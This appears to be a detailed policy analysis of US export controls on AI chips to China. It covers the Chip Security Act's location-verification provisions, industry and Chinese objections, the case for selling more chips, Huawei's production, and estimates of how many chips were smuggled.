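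In an on-site audit, an inspector can count the chips, read their serial numbers and ask who is using them, even in a data centre with no internet connection. But BIS had only 12 export control officers abroad in 2025, while a server can test thousands of chips every day. An audit also shows only what was in the building at the time. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, complained that the bill mentions "periodic" audits but does not require surprise visits, so an owner with warning could move things before inspectors arrived. Rehman is a blogger with no legal background, but the objection is sound. The two methods would work better together, with officials using failed delay checks to decide which data centres to visit first.

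### What the Chip Security Act would require

Huizenga's original House bill, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. It left the choice of method open, and its definition of a "chip security mechanism" covered software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Licence holders would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. Commerce would also have to study stronger mechanisms and require any it found appropriate.

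The 15 July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) was the first to list acceptable methods. An exporter could use delay checks, periodic audits, or certificates from an American company that kept continuous control of the chips. An American cloud company could therefore vouch for its own data centre in Malaysia. A large American company has a great deal to lose if it lies to BIS, so this is less lax than it may appear, and Brass and Aarne thought basic measures would be enough for such owners.

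In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another version of the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The committee kept the choice of methods and gave Commerce more time.

| Provision | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Chips must have mechanisms that verify their location | A mechanism must make it possible to verify whether chips have gone to forbidden destinations, as far as practicable |
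| Deadline for that requirement | 180 days | One year |
| Methods | Any feasible software, firmware, hardware or physical measure | The same, with audits and delay checks among the listed options |
| When companies must report to BIS | When they get credible information about diversion or tampering | When a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, after reasonable time for repairs |
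| Stronger mechanisms | Study due after one year; Commerce must then require what it finds appropriate | Study due after two years; Commerce may then require them |

Rehman criticised the longer deadlines, under which stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the bill passed. But the committee tightened the reporting rule. Under the May 2025 bill, a company whose chips had stopped responding might have had nothing to report, because a lack of response is not clear evidence of smuggling. Under the March 2026 text, the company would have to report that it could no longer confirm where the chips were. The new rule suits a delay check, which is much better at clearing honest owners than at proving that a particular chip is in China.

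That improvement may not last. In June 2026 Huizenga proposed softer wording in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would let Commerce decide whether to require reporting, and set different requirements for different regions and companies. It makes sense to require more of a new trading company in Malaysia than of a long-established cloud provider in Germany. But if nobody has to report failed checks, an exporter could run the system and ignore the results.

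By this stage the bill no longer required enforcement inside the chips. Exporters could comply through audits and certificates if Commerce allowed it. This change addressed many of the industry's complaints, but it also restored some of the reliance on paperwork and scarce inspectors that had led people to propose a technical check.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million between 2026 and 2031. The estimate excludes what exporters would spend on security mechanisms for chips that already need a licence, because budget law does not treat licence conditions as a mandate on business. It therefore does not show whether the requirement would be cheap for Nvidia.

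### Foreign buyers and the fear of a remote switch

Some opponents feared that a chip able to report its location could also be turned off from abroad. Foster had given them some reason to fear this when he told Reuters, before he and Huizenga introduced the bill, that he also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The May 2025 bill had no such rule, but it ordered Commerce to study ways of changing how illegally acquired chips function, and Commerce could later have had to require one of them.

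On 18 July 2025 the Foundation for American Innovation wrote that opponents might accuse the bill of calling for GPS tracking, geofencing or kill switches "when it does nothing of the kind". This was fair to the draft of 15 July. In that draft the sponsors had removed the study and added a clause stating that nothing in the Act directed Commerce to require a kill switch. It was less fair to the bill as introduced. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft as prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process, but the July clause is weaker because it does not forbid kill switches.

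On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor safety risks" in the H20. The Trump administration had allowed sales of the chip to resume about two weeks earlier. Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* that the regulator cited unnamed American experts who supposedly believed Nvidia could already track its chips and disable them remotely. The regulator also mentioned the American proposals for location tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control.

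The regulator offered no technical evidence in the statement that Tang describes, and the American bill had not yet moved in Congress. The summons is therefore poor evidence that the H20 had a backdoor, but it better supports the industry's warning about trust, since a mere proposal in Washington had given Beijing a reason, or at least an excuse, to question a chip that Nvidia was allowed to sell in China. A Chinese company that lawfully owned H20s had little to fear from someone learning which country they were in, but much more to fear from a foreign government being able to turn them off. Some supporters of location checks had openly discussed that possibility. Brass and Aarne wrote that regulators could one day shut down or slow chips in forbidden places, and the unsigned memo suggests doing so when chips fail checks, though only after engineers have thoroughly tested the system.

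The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law raised a different security problem. It compared the proposal to the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in government access. The government repeatedly said Clipper was secure, but in 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw, and hardly anyone adopted it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Clipper would have let officials read private messages, while a delay check needs only a signature and a time. Still, owners would have to open their networks to the landmark servers, and any additional software that accepts outside messages gives hackers something else to attack. Data centres with military or medical customers would have good reason to choose audits instead.

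### Was it feasible?

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the technology trade group TechNet and other industry bodies asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility before Congress passed anything. Other critics said 180 days was unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. A delay check needs new software rather than a new chip, so that objection has little force against it. Transformer reported an IAPS estimate that Nvidia could introduce the check in as little as six months.

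The CAIS Action Fund replied that the trade groups had set an impossible condition by demanding proof that the system worked at global scale before anyone used it at that scale. This was a good answer to the demand for complete proof, but it did not answer the case for a trial. Commerce could start with exports to a few countries where smuggling was common, measure how often honest owners failed the check, and hire people to try to cheat it. Brass and Aarne had themselves suggested that companies experiment with chips at particularly high risk of diversion.

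By May 2025, Nvidia itself had acknowledged that a system that sent limited information about a chip's location was technically feasible. In December 2025 it confirmed that it had built one. According to Fudzilla's *Nvidia cooks up chip-tracking tech* (2025), the software uses the communication delay between a chip and Nvidia's servers, together with security features already in its GPUs, to indicate which country the chip is in. Nvidia said it had first developed the software to help data centres monitor their machines' performance, and it made installation optional.

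Optional software can help an honest company find stolen or moved equipment, but a buyer who plans to send chips to China won't install it. The Foundation for American Innovation had hoped that an update could also locate chips that Nvidia had already exported, but their owners in China would have good reason to refuse it. The software becomes useful against smugglers only if sellers make it a condition of sale and follow up when a chip does not respond.

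In March 2026, three months after Nvidia's announcement, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had taken a different position in private. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he said they never put anything in writing but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's questions.

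Foster is a sponsor of the bill, and no document confirms his account. But it is consistent with what Nvidia had already said and built, so there is little reason to doubt that the company could make its chips perform a delay check. The association could still fairly call a compulsory system "untested" against buyers who want to cheat, but it weakened that objection by also calling the basic technology "infeasible," which was not a fair description.

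### The promise of more exports

Many supporters presented location checks as a way to sell more American chips abroad. The CAIS Action Fund argued that without them, BIS had to choose between broad restrictions that pushed buyers towards Chinese suppliers and generous licences that let smugglers obtain more chips. If officials could see that chips had stayed in, for example, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, they could approve larger sales there. The bill encourages "increased flexibility in export controls", and under it Commerce would recommend ways of easing controls for chips with approved mechanisms.

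Those would only be recommendations, and BIS could still refuse a licence for a chip that had passed every location check. The promise is most believable where fear of smuggling is the main reason for a refusal. If officials worry that a Chinese developer will rent the chips, proof that the chips are still in Malaysia will not reassure them.

Nvidia also had little reason to accept a new requirement in return for sales it might get anyway. The week Huizenga and Foster introduced their bill, President Trump was in the Middle East announcing deals to send AI chips there, with no such law in place. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace later told Transformer that location verification was useful policy only if the American government still cared about restricting China's access to chips, and that this might not be true for much longer.

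## The argument for selling more

The case for selling chips to China contained several claims that need to be tested separately, though critics often treated it as one argument. Its supporters denied that many chips were leaking. They also made the substitution argument, which holds that the controls failed because Chinese buyers turned to Huawei and other domestic suppliers, which then improved faster. Jensen Huang denied the leaks and made the substitution argument within four days in May 2025. People sometimes attribute a third claim to the same camp, that China gets American chips anyway and so the controls only cost American companies sales, but it is much harder to find anyone prominent who used smuggling as a reason to sell.

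### What Huang said in May 2025

Huang made his denial to Bloomberg News in Taipei on 17 May. *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (Droulers, 2025) reported his argument that Nvidia's newest system, which holds 72 GPUs, weighs nearly two tons, so nobody would carry it off in a backpack. He also said that buyers monitored themselves "very carefully" because they knew diversion was forbidden and wanted to keep buying from Nvidia.

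Huang's point about weight was true of Nvidia's largest product but not of everything it sold. In the Houston case, which was still secret in May, H100 boards had already reached Hong Kong. The Singapore fraud charges were already public, so Huang went too far in saying there was "no evidence." He could fairly have said there was no proof, because no court had found that a controlled chip reached China.

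Huang made the denial just after visiting the Middle East with President Trump's delegation, while welcoming the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, which was partly meant to stop buyers in other countries from sending chips on to China. The denial was a reason to trust customers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and he was not talking about sales to China itself.

On 21 May, at a technology show in the same city, Huang called the controls on China "a failure". *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) quotes him as saying that the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent at the start of Joe Biden's presidency to 50 per cent. If Chinese researchers could not get enough Nvidia chips, he said, "they will use their own". *Nvidia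 is nixing China from its financial forecasts* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Nvidia had lost $2.5 billion in H20 sales in one quarter and taken a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell.

The fall in Nvidia's market share is weaker evidence than it seems, because the percentage alone cannot show how much of the change came from Huawei's success and how much from the American ban. Suppose Chinese buyers get 95 chips a year from Nvidia and 5 from domestic suppliers. If the controls cut Nvidia's sales to 5 and domestic suppliers don't increase production, Nvidia's share drops from 95 to 50 per cent, even though nobody has found a substitute and China gets 90 per cent fewer chips. In reality, Chinese suppliers did grow, and Nvidia still sold billions of dollars' worth of chips.

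Huang's two statements are compatible, because Chinese buyers had more reason to turn to Huawei if few chips leaked. Heavy smuggling would count against both. Someone who pays above the American price for a smuggled Nvidia chip, without support from the maker, presumably doesn't think a Huawei chip would do as well. Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026) draws the same conclusion in its headline. Heavy smuggling wouldn't fully refute the substitution argument, because a company could train its models on smuggled chips and run them on Huawei's.

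Some of Huang's later remarks are harder to reconcile. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said China had abundant computing power of the kind needed to train Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking abilities, and could simply connect more of its older chips. But he also said Chinese researchers wrote clever algorithms because they were "limited in compute". Smith (2026), an economics blogger, asks in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* why anyone would pay Nvidia's prices if cheap old chips were good enough. Huang could answer that China would manage without Nvidia but at a higher cost. Supporters of the controls would welcome that answer, since much of the controls' purpose is to raise China's costs.

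### Did anyone argue from smuggling to sales?

The closest scholarly version of this argument is *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley. It describes the controls as "widely known to be permeable" and calls hardware-centred controls futile. Its main example, however, is Tencent's use of the H20, which Nvidia could lawfully sell at the time, for its Hunyuan-Large model. The example shows that good engineers can do a lot with a weaker chip, but it provides little evidence about smuggling.

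In August 2025, Nvidia said that the controls on the H20 had not stopped China's progress in AI and had only stifled American economic and technological leadership, according to Tom's Hardware. It did not base this argument on smuggling. The H20 ban had lasted only about three months, which was too short to show what a lasting ban would do.

Other writers mention smuggling as one weakness of the controls but recommend something other than sales. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) lists leaky enforcement alongside more efficient algorithms, but it recommends additional controls, such as checks on who uses advanced models through the cloud. The CSIS scholars who described Huawei's shell companies considered China's drive for self-sufficiency more important than smuggling. An essay in Tech Policy Press begins with a report of hundreds of attempts by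 Chinese military bodies to get Nvidia chips and discusses whether the American strategy is working. It then repeats the substitution argument, that Chinese companies rely much less on American technology than they did five years ago.

A better argument for selling more is that legal sales can remove the demand for smuggled chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites reporting that there was practically no demand for large-scale smuggling while Nvidia could legally sell the A800 and H800. But legal sales had this effect because those chips were nearly as good as the banned ones, so a much weaker legal chip would leave plenty of demand for smuggling. The same paper also treats the sale of the A800 and H800 as a mistake that helped DeepSeek.

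### Sacks, Lutnick and Krishnan

At the White House, David Sacks used both of Huang's arguments. In June 2025 he said people talked about AI chips as if someone could smuggle them in a briefcase, when they came in two-ton server racks. "They don't walk out doors," he said, adding that it was easy to verify where they were (Alper, 2025, *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*). Supporters of stricter enforcement could have used that last remark against the industry's complaint that checks would be a burden. The CAIS Action Fund also quotes Sacks as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable", which does not fit well with playing down the risk.

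When the administration agreed in July to let the H20 back into China, Sacks called it a "deprecated chip" and argued that American companies should sell chips there to take market share from Huawei, according to *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025). He still opposed selling China the best American chips, as the headline indicates.

On the same day, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the United States was selling China only its "fourth best" chip. Quartz quotes him as saying that China was "more than capable of building their own" and that the aim was to stay one step ahead, so that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack". The stack is the chips and software that developers build on. A major reason developers stay with it is CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Developers who have written code for CUDA have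 to adapt it before it will run well on a Huawei chip, and may decide that the work is not worth it.

Lutnick's rule requires the chip on sale to be somewhat better than what China can make, so each time Huawei improves, Washington has to allow the sale of something more powerful. In August, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which had investigated DeepSeek, proposed a stricter version. The government would allow chips no more than slightly better than the best China could make in quantity, and would also limit China's total computing power to 10 per cent of America's. The committee had opposed H20 sales outright a month earlier, but its proposal accepted some of the case for keeping Chinese buyers dependent. It did not explain in detail how to measure or cap the computing power of a country that also makes its own chips.

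Sriram Krishnan, who worked under Sacks, says in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) that the measure of success is market share, and that American exports reduce the revenue of companies like Huawei, which slows their technical progress. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had argued earlier the same afternoon that such sales defeat their own purpose, because even older American chips help China build better models, which then compete with American ones. They were partly talking about different markets, since Krishnan was thinking mainly about who sells chips and Amodei about who has the best models.

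Krishnan also tried to reassure people worried about the sales. "We're not giving them these GPUs in enough quantity," he said, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership*. But if the quantity is too small to help Chinese developers much, it is probably also too small to take much business from Huawei.

### The case from people with less to gain

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes the substitution argument without Nvidia's financial interest and without mentioning smuggling. It argues that scarcity gives Huawei a bigger market and so a reason to invest more. It adds that Huawei sells phones and other devices in much of Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, where buyers might also choose Huawei chips for their data centres so that everything works together. The essay recommends selling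 China highly capable chips, but not the most capable ones.

The argument about other countries depends on Huawei having chips to spare. American officials also tried to limit Huawei's sales there directly by warning companies in May 2025 against using its Ascend chips. Vaid (2025) reported in *US export curbs on AI chips to China 'a failure'* that China's commerce ministry demanded an immediate correction.

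Rakesh Kumar, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois who has consulted for chip companies, wanted to abandon the chip controls. In *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, Kumar (2025) argues that advanced chips mainly make AI cheaper, and that China can save money in other ways, such as through efficient software and plentiful electricity. He also argues that many uses, such as face recognition and logistics, do not need the best chips. This is a strong argument against expecting the controls to keep AI out of China, but a weaker one against the more modest aim of keeping China's best models behind, since chips are a large part of what those models cost.

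Kumar saw signs that the benefits of the most advanced models were levelling off. A second Brookings essay, which defends the decision to license the H200, similarly argues that AI progress had reached a plateau, and that the critics' fears make sense only if superintelligence is near. The claim of a plateau looked wrong by April 2026, when Patel and Huang were arguing about whether China could train something like Mythos. But the essay was right that the dispute depends on how fast AI improves. The faster it improves, the more a temporary shortage of chips sets China back, and the less it matters that Huawei may catch up in the 2030s.

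Two other advocates of looser controls had business interests. Aaron Ginn runs a company that makes software for GPU data centres. He said the American lead in chips was under twelve months and that Huawei could offer something 80 per cent as good with no risk that Washington would cut off the supply, according to TBPN Digest's *Aaron Ginn* (2025). Paul Triolo is a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, according to AI Proem's *Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips*. An Asia Society essay that disagrees with him says he wanted to lift controls on memory chips altogether. Lifting them would have helped Huawei directly, because memory is what it lacks most.

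### What Huawei could make

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power available for AI, estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Its estimates for Nvidia are 4.5 million and 5.9 million. In 2025, supporters of the Chip Security Act said Huawei could make only 200,000 a year. If Epoch is right, their figure was far too low, and people who warned about Huawei's growth were at least partly right.

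Other published figures are easy to misread. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, citing Bloomberg, reports a plan to make 600,000 chips in 2026, about double the 2025 figure, but this counts only the 910C model. The article also mentions up to 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Each 910C contains two, so 1.6 million would make at most 800,000 such chips.

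The number of chips also exaggerates Huawei's position. Its best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch puts Huawei's total output in 2026 at the computing power of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's at that of 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much. Huawei may be able to meet a larger share than that of China's needs, because Nvidia sells to the whole world.

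Huawei is more competitive at running models than at training them. How fast a model runs often depends on how quickly the chip can read from its memory. By Epoch's rough prices, one version of the 950 offers as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300, a recent Blackwell chip. Huawei also connects many more chips into one system than Nvidia does, with 384 in its current product and 8,192 planned for the next. Kumar describes such systems as more powerful than any of Nvidia's. That may be true of the chips' combined theoretical performance, but Huawei has not published figures showing how well thousands of them work together. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

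Much of Huawei's output has also depended on foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. The two million dies that Huawei reportedly obtained through shell companies would be enough for about a million 910Cs. Particle News, a news aggregator, cites analysts who put the number of dies at nearly three million and name Sophgo as the intermediary. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to run out of these dies within nine months. It also expected SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to have enough capacity to replace them by the end of that year.

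Memory is harder to replace. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed right beside the processor. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024. Epoch thinks the stacks were enough for one to two million Ascend chips and that Huawei will use them up in 2026. It breaks down that year's production as follows:

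| Chip | Estimated number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese companies can make |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

A third of the chips therefore use foreign memory, and only about one in six uses Chinese HBM. Huawei's growth up to 2026 is poor evidence that the controls produced a self-sufficient competitor, because the company grew partly by stockpiling and getting around the controls. Stricter enforcement against shell companies and memory smugglers would have slowed that growth. The 950PR is better evidence for substitution. It is slower at some tasks, but Huawei designed it around parts that Chinese companies can supply.

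Epoch expects the gap to last. It estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. But under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could produce 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Epoch stresses that this would still be a fraction of Nvidia's output in 2028, but it would be at least 13 times what Huawei makes in 2026, which would matter a great deal to Chinese developers who currently cannot get enough chips.

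Huawei itself is promising faster progress. In September 2026 it announced two new chips for the first and third quarters of 2027 (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). It scheduled the training version three quarters earlier than previously planned, but admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

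### Would American sales slow Huawei down?

That admission is a problem for Krishnan's mechanism. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, a licensed Nvidia chip, like a smuggled one, adds to China's supply instead of taking a sale from Huawei. Banning Nvidia's chips also does not immediately produce more Ascends, because higher demand does not give Huawei more memory to build them with. In the short run, the controls leave China with fewer chips.

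The substitution argument is more convincing over a longer period. A company with guaranteed buyers can charge more and invest in factories without fearing that Nvidia will return and undercut it. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, while Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped to zero. Software may matter even more than money. Epoch, which is otherwise pessimistic about Huawei's prospects, explains that the controls push more Chinese developers onto Ascend chips. They find faults in Huawei's software, Huawei fixes them, and the next developer can switch more easily. Epoch adds that this process has only begun and that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

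Supporters of the controls replied that China would have tried to replace Nvidia in any case. According to a letter promoted by CNAS (2025), Beijing has a decades-old policy of replacing American suppliers, and Xi Jinping backed efforts to replace Nvidia long before the chip controls. Jianli Yang (2025) went further, arguing that the United States should ban the exports entirely because China was pursuing self-reliance anyway.

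The timing supports part of this reply. Huawei first released CANN, its alternative to Nvidia's CUDA, in 2018, four years before the chip controls and a year before the first Trump administration cut the company off from American technology. But Huawei's broader effort to do without American suppliers followed that 2019 cut-off. The CSIS scholars say that China had concentrated its public money on chip manufacturing because it assumed it could keep using Western technology, and that it began spending heavily on basic chip research in response to the controls. American restrictions therefore did not start China's programme, but they probably made it larger and more urgent. Nobody can say by how much, because we can't observe what China would have done if it had been able to buy freely.

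In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi that his earlier worries about the controls had eased. According to CSIS, he said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed for over 70 per cent self-sufficiency across the chip industry by 2028. Advocates of sales could cite this as a sign that the controls had backfired, although Ren had reason to sound confident in front of Xi. His remarks also confirm that the controls had worried him. In June he told Chinese state media that Huawei's chips were one generation behind, while Epoch puts the gap at three to four years.

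Sanders, an analyst quoted by The Cipher Brief, argued that controls on advanced chips were still effective despite the current level of smuggling, because they made AI development much more expensive for China than for its competitors. This is a reasonable response to anyone who expects controls to stop every chip, but it doesn't address the worry that China will pay the extra cost for a few years and then have its own chip industry. How one weighs the two depends largely on whether the next few years of AI development matter more than the decade after them.

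### How Beijing treated the chips it could buy

The White House's case depended on Chinese companies buying American chips if Washington let them. Many wanted to, but after the H20 decision in July 2025, Beijing told technology companies to halt their orders. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remark about addiction insulting. The remark may have hardened their position, but they also had their own reasons to protect domestic suppliers. By September they were telling large companies to stop buying Nvidia chips.

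Beijing was similarly slow to accept the more powerful H200, which the Trump administration formally allowed in January 2026. In May, an opinion piece in The Washington Times cited Lutnick's testimony to Congress that no sales were final and that Chinese policy was an obstacle. Washington licensed more buyers in July, but Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that hardly any chips had arrived.

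That month Beijing considered letting companies including Alibaba and ByteDance buy 200,000 H200s. This was less than half of what the companies had requested, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026). An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 200,000 of them would equal almost a quarter of Huawei's output for the year in computing power. The full request would have equaled nearly half or more.

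The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that those chips were supposed to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have enough electricity to run them.

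Beijing's efforts to keep American chips out give Krishnan's theory some support, because they suggest that it expected the chips to hurt Huawei, though it may also have feared backdoors or wanted something to bargain with. But these efforts also make the theory hard to put into practice. Chinese officials could admit enough Nvidia chips to relieve the worst shortages and block the rest, giving developers some help while Huawei kept its customers. The United States could not prevent this by offering more chips.

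Supporters of the controls also had to explain why Beijing turned away American chips if they were so valuable. The House China committee had written in July 2025 that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese chipmakers could produce. The likely explanation is that Chinese companies needed computing power immediately, while the government was willing to let them go short in order to depend less on the United States. Washington's changes of policy made the government's choice easier to defend, since companies that relied on the H20 had already seen the supply stop once.

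Chinese companies bought quickly once Beijing relaxed its limits. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At the price per chip in the Houston smuggling case, that would be roughly 100,000 chips. In November, a day after Washington issued new export rules, Nvidia announced that it would stop the sales, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Chinese companies bought these chips in a year when Huawei was making more Ascend chips than ever.

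## How many chips leaked, and what the number can prove

Nobody has counted the chips that smugglers have taken to China. Smugglers hide their records, Chinese law reportedly limits what BIS can investigate inside the country, and a server company that sold to a front firm may not know where its products went. Researchers have therefore estimated the total from court papers, news reports and online advertisements. The two main estimates are about 140,000 chips for 2024 and about 660,000 H100-equivalents in total through the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The second figure is larger mostly because it includes an extra year and uses a different unit.

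### The estimate for 2024

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 controlled chips to China in 2024. By the time CNAS published the paper in June 2025, earlier versions of the figure had already entered the debate over the Chip Security Act.

Grunewald and Fist considered two routes. In the one they thought much more likely, front companies buy fairly small numbers of chips abroad and vendors sell them in China. *The Wall Street Journal* had found more than 70 such vendors and made contact with 25. Grunewald and Fist assumed that there were between 38 and 150, and that the average vendor sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. A computer picked a random value from each range, multiplied them, and repeated this many times to get a range of possible totals. Values near the middle of the two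 ranges, about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month, give 75 × 130 × 12 = 117,000 chips a year. The lowest values give fewer than 8,000 and the highest give 1.8 million.

In the other route, a real cloud company in Southeast Asia orders 10,000 to 100,000 chips in a year, installs some of them, and sends at least 40 per cent on to China. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75 per cent chance that smugglers relied only on small vendors, a 20 per cent chance that they used both routes, and a 5 per cent chance that this whole account was wrong.

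The central figure depends heavily on a few large deals. The news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected suggested an average of only about 200 chips per vendor per year, the bottom of the range they used. At that rate, 75 vendors would have sold 15,000 chips. They allowed for a much higher average because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. This was reasonable, since one big vendor can outsell dozens of small ones, but nobody knows how many big vendors there were.

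They also searched three Chinese online platforms and found 57 advertisements for servers with banned chips and 75 for individual GPUs. Some sellers on one platform said how many GPUs they had in stock, and the average was 1,200 for those selling servers and 400 for those selling individual GPUs. If every advertiser had the average stock, the total would be 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400, or about 98,000 GPUs. Grunewald and Fist called these data patchy and probably unreliable, because some of the advertisements may have been fake. The search is good evidence that a market existed, but its size can't be estimated reliably from these data.

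The paper sometimes claims more than its model supports. It says the evidence strongly suggests that at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, but under the model a total that high is only more likely than not. In an appendix, Grunewald and Fist acknowledge that they focused on how smuggling could succeed and probably underestimated the difficulties.

### Epoch AI's estimate through 2025

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and measures computing power instead of the number of chips. The 400 A100s in the Florida case, for example, count as 126 H100-equivalents, while one B200 counts as about 2.5. A smuggler who switches from H100s to B200s can ship fewer chips and still add more to the total. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

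Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it listed the chips that prosecutors and journalists said smugglers had diverted, leaving out attempts known to have failed. In the Houston case, Hsu had agreed to buy about 7,000 chips, but Epoch counted only the 1,776 H100s that it believed, based on the plea deal, had reached China. The list comes to 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost nine-tenths of that total comes from two cases, the indictment over $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers and a gap of about 50,000 chips between what Megaspeed, the Singapore start-up, had imported and what Nvidia could find in Megaspeed's data centres.

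Epoch AI assumed that at least half of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of the missing Megaspeed chips did. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of those chips at other warehouses, but did not give a count. If Nvidia is right, the Megaspeed part of the estimate should be much smaller.

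Epoch then allowed for undiscovered smuggling. Its central assumption was that about a quarter of the trade had been discovered, a rate it based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the known cases, after all the discounts, amount to 130,000 H100-equivalents, the total at that rate is 520,000. At a detection rate of 10 per cent it is 1.3 million, and at 80 per cent it is about 160,000. These results are close to Epoch's own for the export end, which have a median of 530,000 and a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate therefore affects the total more than almost anything in the court papers, but Epoch gives its range as 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note.

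At the Chinese end, Epoch started from Grunewald and Fist's ranges for vendors and sales, adjusted them for 2025, and added chips that buyers had brought in without a dealer. This produced a median of 700,000. Epoch then combined the two results into its published estimate of 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, gives a third figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. It took the 2024 estimate from Grunewald and Fist and counted their 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's conversion gives 103,000, because many of the chips were A100s.

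| Estimate (median, with 90% range) | 2024, chips | 2024, H100-equivalents | 2025, H100-equivalents | Through 2025, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
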